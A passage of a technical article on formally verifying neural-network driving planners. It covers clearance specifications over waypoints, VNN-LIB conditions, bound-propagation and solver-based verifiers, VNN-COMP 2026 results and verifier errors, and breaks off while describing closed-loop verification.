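A proof only has to establish the sign of the score. Because the score falls gradually as a path gets worse, a search program can look for collisions by seeking lower scores, and a training program can try to raise the score.

### From a drive to a list of waypoints

For a network that computes its outputs from its inputs in one pass, Seshia and colleagues describe a standard form of requirement. A precondition $P$ restricts the inputs, and a postcondition $Q$ must then hold for the outputs:

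$$\forall x:\ P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x, f(x))$$

Here $f$ is the network and $P$ defines the input region. A planner like DrivoR outputs four seconds of driving at once, as eight poses, so the temporal operator "always" becomes a conjunction that requires enough clearance at each of the eight waypoints. The result is a condition on 24 numbers, three for each pose.

Safe distance can't be written this way for networks such as those of ACAS Xu, which output only the next action. For a network that only recognises objects, Seshia and colleagues derived constraints on its inputs from a requirement on the whole vehicle, but they regard these as a guide to where counterexamples might be, not as a specification of the network.

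The condition must also allow for the tracking controller's errors. If the controller keeps the car within 0.3 metres of the plan, the plan needs 0.3 metres more clearance than the rule requires.

### Four comparisons for each waypoint

Suppose a stationary car, 4 metres long and 2 metres wide, is blocking the lane 30 to 34 metres ahead. The ego vehicle is the same size, each waypoint marks its centre, and the rule requires half a metre of clearance. Calculating the gap between two outlines is awkward, so engineers treat the ego vehicle as a point and enlarge the obstacle to compensate. The obstacle grows by 2.5 metres at each end (half the ego vehicle's length plus the clearance) and by 1.5 metres on each side (half its width plus the clearance). The centre of the ego vehicle must stay out of the resulting rectangle, which extends from 27.5 to 36.5 metres ahead and 2.5 metres to either side.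 The rectangle is slightly stricter than the rule at its corners, where a car centred exactly on one has 0.71 metres of clearance.

The calculation assumes that the ego vehicle points straight ahead. If it turns by 10 degrees, its outline extends 1.33 metres to each side of its centre instead of 1 metre. An engineer can enlarge the obstacle enough for all headings up to 10 degrees and separately prove that the planned heading stays within that range. Allowing for every possible heading requires enlarging the obstacle by 2.24 metres in all directions, which is half the vehicle's diagonal.

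If $x_k$ is the distance ahead at waypoint $k$ and $y_k$ the distance to the side, the waypoint avoids the rectangle when

$$x_k < 27.5 \ \text{ or }\ x_k > 36.5 \ \text{ or }\ y_k < -2.5 \ \text{ or }\ y_k > 2.5$$

The car has to be short of the obstacle, beyond it, or to one side of it. Each comparison is linear, but the "or" causes trouble: with eight waypoints and five obstacles there are 40 such choices, and $4^{40}$ ways of combining them. A violation is much simpler, because all four opposite comparisons must hold at once:

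$$27.5 \le x_k \le 36.5 \ \text{ and }\ -2.5 \le y_k \le 2.5$$

A verifier can therefore search for violations one waypoint and one obstacle at a time. If all 40 searches show that no input in the region leads to a violation, every planned waypoint is clear of every obstacle. To keep the "AV moving" condition, an engineer can add a fifth comparison that checks, for example, whether the car has advanced more than 5 centimetres since the previous waypoint.

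VNN-LIB, the standard file format for these conditions, also describes violations. A violation at the fourth waypoint looks like this, with waypoints and coordinates numbered from zero:

```
(assert (and (>= Y[3,0] 27.5) (<= Y[3,0] 36.5)
             (>= Y[3,1] -2.5) (<= Y[3,1] 2.5)))
```

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest for verification programs that uses the format. In the contest, a file can join many violations with "or", so all 40 fit into a single file. A property counts as proved if no input satisfies the file, and as violated if a program finds an input that does.

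The engineer has to negate the safety rule by hand, which *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) lists among the format's weaknesses. If the engineer mistakenly joins the conditions on the eight waypoints with "and" instead of "or", the verifier searches for a path that has all eight waypoints inside the obstacle. It finds none and reports a proof, even if the planner regularly drives through the obstacle. *Vehicle* (2024) presents a tool that reduces this risk. The engineer writes a single specification in terms of the original problem, and the tool translates it into the forms that training and verification programs need.

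### Obstacles that move or vary

In the example, the obstacle's position was fixed. A planner that receives a list of objects should keep its distance wherever the obstacle is, so the obstacle's position is usually an input that can vary. If its centre is at $(o_x, o_y)$, a violation becomes

$$-4.5 \le x_k - o_x \le 4.5 \ \text{ and }\ -2.5 \le y_k - o_y \le 2.5$$

These comparisons are still linear, but they involve inputs and outputs together, which version 1.0 of VNN-LIB couldn't handle. One benchmark in the competition works around this by adding connections that copy the network's inputs to its outputs, followed by a layer that computes the required combinations.

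An obstacle moving at a constant velocity can be treated the same way. At time $t_k$ its centre has moved to $o_x + u_x t_k$, which is linear in the obstacle's position and velocity because $t_k$ is known. For a pedestrian who might walk in any direction at up to 5 km/h, the rectangle has to grow with time, with an extra 0.7 metres on every side at the first waypoint and 5.6 metres at the last.

### When the comparisons stop being linear

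A round obstacle of radius $r$ leads to the quadratic condition $(x_k-o_x)^2 + (y_k-o_y)^2 \ge r^2$. An engineer can keep the problem linear by putting an octagon around the circle, so that a violation occurs when eight linear inequalities all hold. The octagon's corners stick out by about 8 per cent of the radius, or 0.2 metres for a radius of 2.5 metres, so the new condition is stricter but never misses a violation of the original.

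A rectangle rotated by a known angle is no harder to handle than an upright one, because the sine and cosine of the angle are constants. But if the angle is an input, such as another car's heading, the condition multiplies positions by sines and cosines that vary. The same happens if the ego vehicle's outline has to follow its planned heading exactly.

The formula for braking distance contains the square of the speed. With a reaction time of 1 second and braking at 4 m/s², a car needs 64.1 metres to stop from 19 m/s and 70 metres from 20 m/s. If the input region contains only speeds between these two, requiring 70 metres is safe and exceeds the distance needed by at most 5.9 metres. For speeds between 10 and 20 m/s, the same requirement would be wasteful, since the car needs only 22.5 metres at 10 m/s. Dividing the region into narrow speed ranges, each with its own fixed distance, avoids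 most of the waste but adds cases to prove.

The other option is to write the non-linear condition directly. Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, announced last December in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025), allows this up to a point. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives a grammar that lets users add, subtract, multiply and compare values, and join conditions with "and" and "or", but has no division, square root, sine or cosine. That is enough for the RSS formula if the braking rates are fixed, because dividing by a fixed number is the same as multiplying by its inverse. It is also enough for circles, since comparing squared distances avoids the square root. Users still have to build sines and cosines into the network. One competition benchmark about electrical power grids does this. The first part of its network predicts a solution, and the second part computes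 how much that solution violates the physical constraints.

A verifier may not support every condition that can be written. Roy and colleagues let verifiers declare which features they support, so a verifier without non-linear arithmetic can still conform to the standard. The *VNN-LIB Solver Database* collects these declarations so that users can search for a verifier that supports, for example, a particular kind of arithmetic. In the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the main track had a version 2.0 specification. The competing verifiers could process most of these specifications and went back to version 1.0 when one contained something they didn't support.

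Rounding is another complication, because many verifiers treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, while the car's computer rounds at every step. Roy and colleagues allow this only if the author declares the values as real, accepting that the result may be unsound for the network as it runs. The competition had a related problem with counterexamples that barely break a condition. Since 2026 its organisers have given full points for a counterexample that misses by up to $10^{-4}$ (a tenth of a millimetre for outputs in metres), but they don't use such a counterexample to overturn another program's proof.

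### Between two waypoints

A condition on waypoints does not cover what happens between them. At 20 m/s, waypoints half a second apart are 10 metres apart, but the enlarged obstacle in the example of the stationary car is only 9 metres long. A planner could put one waypoint at 27 metres and the next at 37 metres, both in the middle of the lane. The two cars are a metre apart at each waypoint, so both waypoints pass the check, but the ego vehicle would have to drive through the obstacle to get from one to the other.

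The same gap appears in published definitions of safety. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) defines a robot's trajectory as safe if its position lies outside every obstacle at each time step. A robot that crosses a thin wall between two steps would satisfy this definition.

Extra clearance at the waypoints closes the gap. With waypoints $\tau$ seconds apart, every moment in between is at most $\tau/2$ seconds from the nearest waypoint. In that time a vehicle with a maximum speed of $v_e$ travels at most $v_e\tau/2$, so its clearance can't be more than $v_e\tau/2$ smaller than at that waypoint. For a static obstacle, it is therefore enough to require

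$$\Delta_{\text{waypoint}} = \Delta + \frac{v_e\,\tau}{2}$$

The extra clearance is half the distance the vehicle can travel between waypoints, here 5 metres. Without more information about the path, no smaller margin would be enough, because a thin post halfway between two waypoints is exactly 5 metres from both. If the obstacle can also move, at up to $v_o$, the margin grows to $(v_e+v_o)\,\tau/2$, because the vehicle and the obstacle can move towards each other. This is 5.35 metres for a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h and 10 metres for an oncoming car at 20 m/s.

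Five metres of extra clearance on every side is far too much for a road, where parked cars may stand a metre from the car's path. But a car moves much more slowly sideways than forwards. If its sideways speed never exceeds 1 m/s, a margin of 0.25 metres on each side is enough, and only the two ends of the rectangle need the full 5 metres. The proof must then also establish the limit on sideways speed.

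Checking more points also reduces the margin. A point on the straight line between two waypoints is a weighted average of them, so its coordinates are still linear in the network's outputs. With four such points in every gap, including the one before the first waypoint, the checks are 0.1 seconds apart and the margin drops from 5 metres to 1 metre, but the number of searches for five obstacles rises from 40 to 200. The real path may curve away from the straight line. If the car's acceleration in any direction stays below $a$, it deviates from steady motion along the line by at most $a\tau^2/8$, which is 0.25 metres at 8 m/s².

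The margin for travel can be dropped, leaving only the 0.25 metres for curvature, if the test instead requires two consecutive waypoints to be both short of the rectangle, both beyond it, both to its left, or both to its right. The straight line between them then can't cross the rectangle. In the example, the pair fails because the waypoint at 27 metres is short of the obstacle and the one at 37 metres is beyond it. The test also rejects some safe paths. A car that moves from 20 metres ahead and 2 metres to the left to 30 metres ahead and 3 metres to the left passes the corner of the rectangle without touching it, but fails because its two waypoints don't meet any of the four conditions together.

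### Describing what the sensors can deliver

The precondition $P$ also needs a formula. If the network's input is a list of objects, $P$ is a set of ranges. For example, the obstacle is 25 to 40 metres ahead and up to 3 metres to either side, and the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 to 20 m/s.

Laser scanners are harder but still manageable under some conditions. Each laser beam measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in one direction, so the scan can be computed from the robot's position and the layout of the obstacles. For a robot among obstacles with straight edges, Sun and colleagues divide the floor plan into pieces within which the scan, converted to coordinates, changes linearly as the robot moves. The set of possible scans from each piece can then be described exactly. The method assumes a known map and a scanner that always faces the same way, and the number of pieces grows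 exponentially with the number of beams and obstacle corners.

Nobody can write such a formula for camera images, because a pedestrian 10 metres away may be wearing any clothing, in any posture, in sun or rain. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that anyone who could write such a formula for stop signs would not need machine learning, because the formula itself would detect the signs.

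Much of the research on image networks therefore uses a narrower input region, which contains one recorded image and every version of it in which each pixel changes by at most a small amount. A proof for this region shows that slight noise cannot change the output, but it doesn't cover the same pedestrian in a different coat. Allowing every possible combination of pixel values is no better. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* that this always produces counterexamples, but experts reject them because the images have no texture and are unlike anything a camera would record.

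### Learning the input condition

In that work, published in 2020, Cheng and colleagues studied a direct perception network, which maps camera images directly to quantities a controller can use. Audi had developed the network as a standby system, and it computes the next waypoint and the car's orientation there. A typical requirement was that the network must never suggest steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. Cheng and colleagues trained a second network to recognise the images for which such a requirement should hold.

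People label images according to whether the road bends to the right, and a small classifier learns to predict the labels from the values of neurons close to the output of Audi's network, rather than from the pixels. The verifier then searches for neuron values for which the classifier predicts a right-hand bend but Audi's network outputs a waypoint far to the left. The problem is small enough to solve because the verifier needs to analyse only the last few layers.

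Not every combination of neuron values can come from a real image, so the search needs limits. Limits calculated from all possible pixel values are too loose to be useful. Cheng and colleagues instead recorded the smallest and largest value of each neuron on the training images, which came from one stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany. These ranges were often still too loose, so they also recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons. The proof depends on the assumption that every future image will produce values within these limits, so a monitor in the car has to check each image and raise a warning if its values fall outside them.

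With this method they proved that the network never suggests steering far left on a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight on, and they suspect that the cause is the network itself. Both results depend on the classifier being right. The proof does not cover images of right-hand bends that the classifier misses. If one image in a hundred is of this kind, a car that processes ten images a second would encounter one every ten seconds on average.

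The most relevant result for safe distance is that a classifier Cheng and colleagues trained to recognise traffic in the neighbouring lanes did little better than chance. They think this is because a network discards information not needed for its output, so little about those vehicles is left in the last layers. If they are right, the waypoint hardly depends on whether there is a car in the next lane, and there is no way to state a clearance condition for that car at this point in the network.

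Xie and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the second network the image itself. This "specification network" might detect stop signs, and the property would then require the driving network to slow down whenever the specification network detects one. For clearance, it could estimate the distance to a pedestrian. They suggest training it on different data from the driving network, and preferably giving it a different design, so that the two don't make the same mistakes. If both networks miss a sign, the property doesn't require the driving network to slow down. The verifier also has to analyse two complete networks instead of a few layers, and Xie and colleagues tested the idea on images of traffic signs and handwritten digits that are much smaller than those from a driving camera. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) replaces the specification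 network with CLIP, a general model that relates images to text, so that engineers can write conditions using everyday concepts.

### Generating the images instead

Seshia and colleagues suggested an alternative, which is to describe inputs by their meaning, such as which road users are present and where, and have a renderer turn the description into pixels. The input region is then a range of scenes, which an engineer can easily write down.

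In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) used a neural network as the renderer for an aircraft that taxis along a runway guided by a camera on its wing. This generator produces an image of 8 by 16 pixels from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for other variation, such as how much of the centre line is visible. Joining the generator to the controller gives one network with 4 inputs instead of 128. Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway for every image the generator can produce. To find out how much the proof covers, they calculated how close the generator can come to each of the 10,000 simulator images they had trained it on.

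*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) applies the idea to emergency braking. The car has to stop short of a stationary obstacle, and the generator produces the camera image for each distance. The paper divides the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, and for 38 per cent of them it does not determine whether the car always stops in time. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses the same generator and settles every cell. The car always stops in time from 6,536 cells, and each of the other 3,464 contains at least one start from which it fails.

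Akinwande and colleagues also built a generator whose inputs are physical quantities such as lighting, so a range of inputs corresponds to a range of conditions. The earlier generators vary their images using random numbers with no physical meaning, so nobody can tell which weather or lighting a given range covers. The new generator also reproduces the scene better. Its colour images score 0.82 for structural similarity, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.49 for the earlier generator. With it they decided more than 80 per cent of the cells for a car with a colour camera, though they had to replace part of the car's original vision network with a type that is easier to verify.

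These images are 32 by 32 pixels, and DrivoR takes in about 3,000 times as many numbers. The images also come from a driving simulator, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their generator to a real camera. The proof does not cover glare from low sun on a wet road, for example, if the generator never learned that kind of glare.

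## Proving the condition for every input in a region

Once an engineer has written the input region and the condition as formulas, a verifier has to show that no input in the region violates the condition. If the planner had a single input, a program could try every value, since a 32-bit floating-point number has about 5.2 million possible values between 20 and 30. Five such inputs have about $4\times10^{33}$ combinations, which is too many to try, so verifiers calculate with whole ranges of inputs instead. They compute limits that the network's outputs cannot exceed anywhere in the region, and check whether the condition holds even at those limits.

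A planner with two neurons is small enough to work through by hand. An obstacle stands still at a gap $g$ of 20 to 30 metres, and in each step the network plans an advance of $y$ metres:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(g-10) - 0.5\,\text{ReLU}(g-25)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The rule requires at least 5 metres to remain after the advance, so the property is $g - y \ge 5$. The network stops 10 metres short of the obstacle for gaps up to 25 metres, and leaves an extra half metre for each metre of gap beyond that. The remaining gap is therefore between 10 and 12.5 metres, so the property holds with a margin of at least 5 metres. A person can see this from the formula because the network has only two neurons, but checking a network with 300 requires a program.

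### Interval propagation

The simplest method replaces each input value with a range and passes the ranges through the network layer by layer. The program computes the upper end of a weighted sum from the upper end of each input with a positive weight and the lower end of each input with a negative weight. It does the opposite for the lower end.

| Quantity | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
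| $g$ | 20 | 30 |
| $\text{ReLU}(g-10)$ | 10 | 20 |
| $g-25$ | −5 | 5 |
| $\text{ReLU}(g-25)$ | 0 | 5 |
| $y$ | 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 | 20 − 0 = 20 |
| $g-y$ | 20 − 20 = 0 | 30 − 7.5 = 22.5 |

The intervals guarantee only that the remaining gap is at least 0 metres, so the proof fails although the property is true. The bound of 0 comes from subtracting an advance of 20 metres from a gap of 20 metres. The advance at that gap is actually 10 metres, and the longest advance, 17.5 metres, occurs only at a gap of 30 metres. Interval propagation ignores this connection between gap and advance because it treats $g$ and $y$ as if they could vary independently.

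Splitting the region at 25 metres restores some of the connection. For gaps from 20 to 25 metres, the second neuron outputs zero and $y$ lies between 10 and 15, so at least 20 − 15 = 5 metres remain. For gaps from 25 to 30 metres, $y$ lies between 12.5 and 20, so at least 25 − 20 = 5 metres remain. Both halves satisfy the rule, so the property holds for the whole region.

Interval propagation can guarantee more distance when the pieces are smaller. In this example, it guarantees $10 - w$ metres with pieces $w$ metres wide, so ten 1-metre pieces guarantee 9 metres. But if the rule required the full 10 metres, interval propagation could not prove it with any number of pieces, even though the network satisfies that rule too.

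### Linear bounds

A tighter method keeps track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. CROWN, published in 2018, encloses each neuron between two straight lines. If the value $z$ entering a ReLU neuron lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive, then

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

A neuron whose input is never negative passes it on unchanged, and one whose input is never positive outputs zero, so neither needs an approximation. Only neurons whose input can be positive or negative make the result less exact.

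CROWN starts from the quantity in the property and works backwards through the layers, replacing each undecided neuron with one of its two lines. For a lower bound, it uses the lower line where the neuron's weight is positive and the upper line where it is negative. The result is a linear formula in the inputs alone, and its smallest value over a box of inputs is easy to calculate. The limits $l$ and $u$ for each neuron come from the same procedure applied to the layers before it.

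In the example, the first neuron's input is always positive, so its output is exactly $g - 10$. The remaining gap becomes

$$g - y = g - (g-10) + 0.5\,\text{ReLU}(g-25) = 10 + 0.5\,\text{ReLU}(g-25)$$

The two occurrences of $g$ cancel, which does not happen in interval propagation. The second neuron is undecided because its input ranges from −5 to 5. With $\alpha = 0$, its lower line is zero, so at least 10 metres remain and the proof succeeds without splitting. The upper line gives at most 12.5 metres, and both limits are exact here.

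The guarantee depends on the choice of $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, the lower line is $g - 25$ and the guarantee falls to 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 metres. Every value from 0 to 1 gives a sound bound, so a program can safely search for the best one. According to Ladner and colleagues, the verifier α,β-CROWN does this by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting the slopes in the direction that raises the bound.

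The final bound is rarely this tight for large networks. Each undecided neuron adds a little slack between its two lines, and over thousands of neurons the slack can make the bound useless.

### Exact encodings for solvers

A verifier can also describe the network exactly and pass the problem to a general-purpose solver. Mixed-integer programming finds the smallest or largest value of a linear formula subject to linear constraints, where some of the variables must be whole numbers. A ReLU neuron with input $z$ and output $a$ needs one such variable, $\delta$, which is either 0 or 1:

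$$a \ge 0, \qquad a \ge z, \qquad a \le u\,\delta, \qquad a \le z - l\,(1-\delta)$$

The constraints force $a = 0$ and $z \le 0$ when $\delta = 0$, and $a = z$ and $z \ge 0$ when $\delta = 1$. The second neuron in the example has $l = -5$ and $u = 5$, so $\delta$ indicates whether the gap is below or above 25 metres. The solver minimises $g - y = 10 + 0.5a$ and returns 10, along with a gap that gives this minimum. If the minimum broke the rule, that gap would be a counterexample.

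In the worst case, the solver has to try both values of $\delta$ for every undecided neuron, so the number of combinations doubles with each undecided neuron. To avoid most of this work, it first lets $\delta$ take any value between 0 and 1. The four constraints then describe a triangle whose top edge is CROWN's upper line. If the minimum over this larger set satisfies the rule, as it does in the example, the solver can stop. Narrow limits $l$ and $u$ make the triangles smaller, so α,β-CROWN calculates these limits with its linear bounds before it passes a small network to a mixed-integer solver.

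A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver searches for a gap between 20 and 30 metres that, under the network's equations, leaves less than 5 metres. It assumes each neuron is either active or inactive and checks the assumption with arithmetic. Assuming the first neuron is inactive requires $g \le 10$, which contradicts the input region, so the solver records that this neuron is always active and doesn't try the inactive case again. If the second neuron is inactive, exactly 10 metres remain; if it is active, 10 or more remain. Both cases contradict the requirement of less than 5 metres, so no violation exists. NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, combines this way of learning from contradictions with bounds on the network's values.

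### Branch and bound

Most leading verifiers use branch and bound, which combines fast bounds with splitting. The program first calculates a bound for the whole region. If the bound satisfies the property, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the program splits the problem in two, calculates a bound for each part, and keeps splitting the parts that remain undecided. For ReLU networks, a well-designed procedure of this kind eventually reaches an answer, but it may take too long to be practical.

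A program can split either the inputs or the neurons. Halving the range of every input once gives 32 boxes for a network with 5 inputs, but about $2\times10^{25}$ for one with 84. Splitting a neuron means treating its active and inactive cases separately, which removes its slack from the bound. In the two-neuron example, both methods give the same split because the second neuron becomes active at a gap of exactly 25 metres. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research organisation CEA, splits inputs for small problems and neurons for larger ReLU networks.

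Verifiers usually search for a counterexample before attempting a proof, because a single one shows that the condition fails. They start from several inputs and move each one in the direction that reduces the safety margin. In AIhub's *Formal verification for safety evaluation of autonomous vehicles* (2026), the doctoral researcher Abdelrahman Sayed describes this order for a related class of networks. If time runs out, his verifier still reports which parts of the region it has proved safe, and an operator can keep the vehicle out of the rest. Sayed says these calculations are still done before the vehicle operates, but he hopes they will eventually be done during operation.

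The difficulty of verification depends more directly on the number of undecided neurons than on the function the network computes. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites a network so that it computes the same outputs with more undecided neurons. This does not change whether the property holds, but it makes the property harder to prove or disprove. Engineers can also make verification easier by training a network to have fewer undecided neurons.

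### The 2017 highway study

*Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) was an early application to driving decisions, three years before Cheng's work on Audi's waypoint network. It examines networks that suggest how a car should move on a motorway. The 84 inputs describe the car's own recent speeds, the nearest vehicle in each direction and the road. The output is a probability distribution over sideways velocity and forward acceleration. The property to be proved is that the network never suggests a large velocity to the left while there is a vehicle on the left. Cheng and colleagues made this precise by setting a limit on the mean of the distribution.

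The researchers encoded each network for a mixed-integer solver and used it to find the largest leftward velocity the network could suggest with a vehicle on the left. Judging by their labels, the networks had four layers of 10 to 60 neurons each.

| Neurons per layer | Largest velocity towards the other vehicle | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 m/s | 5 seconds |
| 20 | 0.47 m/s | 9 minutes |
| 25 | 2.11 m/s | 28 seconds |
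| 40 | 1.96 m/s | 11 minutes |
| 50 | 1.73 m/s | 3.7 hours |
| 60 | Maximum not found, but at most 3 m/s | 3.1 hours |

The solver ran out of time before finding the maximum for the largest network, but it could prove a fixed limit of 3 m/s. The solver can discard every case that stays below the limit when proving it, but has to keep narrowing the answer down when searching for the maximum.

Cheng and colleagues trained the networks on the same data, after checking that it contained no such risky manoeuvres, but some networks still did not satisfy the property. The differences matter on the road. Under the sideways RSS rule, with the same parameters as in the earlier calculation, a car drifting at 0.47 m/s needs a gap of about 1 metre to a neighbour that keeps straight, and one drifting at 2.11 m/s needs about 5.7 metres, more than the width of a lane. The limit of 3 m/s excludes only extreme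 suggestions, because a car moving sideways at that speed crosses a 3.5-metre lane in 1.2 seconds.

### ACAS Xu, the standard test

The aircraft networks that Bak and Tran later analysed in closed loop became the standard test for open-loop verifiers. Seven variables describe an encounter, and the designers built a separate network for each combination of values of two of them. MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks* lists nine values for the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height, from 0 to 100 seconds, and five possible previous advisories, which makes 45 networks. Each network takes the other five variables as inputs and outputs a score for each of the five advisories. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

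A requirement on the advisory therefore becomes a set of comparisons between scores. Suppose the network must order a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. If $y_1$ is the score for "clear of conflict", the network violates the requirement when

$$y_1 \le y_2 \ \text{ and }\ y_1 \le y_3 \ \text{ and }\ y_1 \le y_4 \ \text{ and }\ y_1 \le y_5$$

These comparisons are linear, and the input region is a range of distances, angles and speeds.

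The developers of Reluplex, an SMT solver for neural networks, wrote ten such properties in 2017. The annual contest VNN-COMP checks four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. The first attempts took between seconds and days per problem, and some never finished. In 2026 the contest allowed 116 seconds per problem, and three verifiers solved all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. PyRAT took one to three seconds on many of them. A counterexample here is an advisory that breaks the stated rule, which does not necessarily lead to a collision.

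The results also indicate how much linear bounds and splitting each contribute. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that uses linear bounds without splitting, proved 54 of the 139 true properties. Agate, an unfinished verifier that splits the inputs but uses plain intervals, proved 85. α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with splitting and proved all 139. The comparison is rough because the programs also differ in other ways.

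### The state of the art in 2026

VNN-COMP runs every tool on hardware of equal cost. In the 2025 contest, seven tools competed on 16 main benchmarks, and α,β-CROWN won, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 contest had 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks, and α,β-CROWN won again. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94 per cent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

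Vibecheck, a new verifier from Stony Brook University, came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It combines most of the techniques described above and had no incorrect results in the main track. PyRAT came third. Like CORA from the Technical University of Munich, it uses zonotopes. These are symmetrical shapes that preserve many of the linear relations between values that intervals lose.

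A network's parameter count does not by itself show whether a verifier can handle it. The networks in the contest range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the largest, an image classifier called VGG16. Those properties concern small changes to a single image, in some cases to a single pixel. The ACAS Xu networks have only 13,000 parameters, but their input regions cover whole ranges of distances and speeds.

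DrivoR has about 40 million parameters, fewer than VGG16, but it is a transformer, a network that computes during each pass how strongly different parts of the input influence one another. This involves multiplying varying quantities together, which is harder to bound than a ReLU. The ViT benchmark tests two small transformers that have at most 76,000 parameters and classify images of 32 by 32 pixels. Each problem allows every pixel value to change by at most 1/255 of its full range. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 problems in the time allowed. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but this result should be treated with caution. The benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they could find a counterexample, so the contest was unlikely to expose a false proof.

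Several benchmarks come close to planning, although none that Ladner and colleagues describe has a network that outputs a trajectory:

| Benchmark | What the property requires | Parameters | Best result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | A suitable turn advisory in a range of encounters | 13,000 | 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples in 186 problems |
| LinearizeNN | Steering commands for a taxiing aircraft that stay close to a simple linear model | 203,000 | 59 proofs and 1 counterexample in 60 problems |
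| cGAN | An accurate distance estimate from a generated image of the vehicle ahead | 500,000 to 68 million | 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples in 21 problems |

The LinearizeNN benchmark contains the image generator and controller that Katz and colleagues built for runway taxiing, and nine tools solved it completely. The networks in all three benchmarks have only four or five inputs. Two of the benchmarks involve images, but their networks have few inputs because they include the image generator.

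A new adaptive cruise control benchmark has nonlinear conditions, which become important for guarantees with no time limit. On the benchmark's 50 problems, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 32 proofs and 17 counterexamples. α,β-CROWN's 34 proofs and the 17 counterexamples from either of the other tools add up to 51, so at least one problem must have received both. The organisers penalised neither side, probably because of their new rule for counterexamples that narrowly miss.

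### Mistakes by verifiers

A program that implements a sound method can still contain errors. In the main track of the 2026 contest, NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. The published counts do not separate false proofs from faulty counterexamples. The difference matters for a vehicle because a false proof could put an unsafe planner on the road, while a faulty counterexample wastes some of an engineer's time.

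The contest counts some unproven answers as proofs. SobolBox tests a network at selected inputs, searches for its most extreme outputs and reports a property as true if none of these outputs violates it. Its developer says these results are unsound. SobolBox still earned points for 115 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties, because the contest gives points for correct answers without checking the reasoning behind them. The organisers want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check, but describe this as a longer-term goal.

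Rounding affects counterexamples as well as proofs. In 2025 Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another because they rounded the network's calculations differently. One remedy is to verify the code that will run in the vehicle. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 C programs for testing this kind of verification. They range from the functions of single neurons to complete networks, and their correct answers were established in advance.

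### A proof about one decision

Even a correct proof of this kind covers only a single output of the network. Because the property limits velocity and not distance, a series of outputs that each satisfy it can still end in a collision. The highway network with 20 neurons per layer, for example, never suggests moving towards the other vehicle at more than 0.47 m/s. If the other vehicle is 1.5 metres away, the proof does not rule out the network suggesting this velocity repeatedly, and the two would collide after about 3 seconds.

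The two-neuron planner satisfies the distance rule for every gap of 5 metres or more, but it can still cause a crash. Suppose each step lasts one second and the car drives at a steady speed within a step. At a gap of 30 metres, the network plans an advance of 17.5 metres, which leaves 12.5 metres. At 12.5 metres, it plans an advance of 2.5 metres, which leaves 10 metres. Both plans satisfy the rule, but the car reaches the 12.5-metre gap at 17.5 m/s and needs 19.1 metres to stop, even if it brakes at 8 m/s². It hits the obstacle at about 10 m/s, or 37 km/h.

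The car could not follow the second plan, but the plan still satisfied the property because the property does not account for speed or braking. A stronger property would require the remaining gap to be at least the stopping distance, which is $y^2/16$ for a car that advances $y$ metres in one second and brakes at 8 m/s². The planner violates this stronger property at every gap in the region above about 22.6 metres. At a gap of 30 metres, for example, it leaves 12.5 metres, but the car needs 19.1 metres to stop.

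## Following the vehicle forward in time

The two-neuron planner crashed because its property did not connect one plan with the next. Closed-loop verification makes this connection by adding a model of the vehicle. Suppose the car starts 29 to 30 metres from the obstacle. The network plans an advance of 17 to 17.5 metres, so one second later the gap is 12 to 12.5 metres and the car is moving at 17 to 17.5 m/s. Even if it brakes at 8 m/s², it would cover at least 13 metres in the next second, so every car in this start set crashes.

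### One control period at a time

Verifiers for larger networks repeat the same kind of round many times. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, describe the usual procedure. The network reads the vehicle's state at fixed intervals, and its output then stays constant until the next reading. Engineers call the interval the control period and the arrangement "sample-and-hold". The verifier begins with the start set, which contains every state the vehicle might start in, and does the following for each control period:

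1. It computes bounds on the network's output for all states in the current set, for example with linear bounds.
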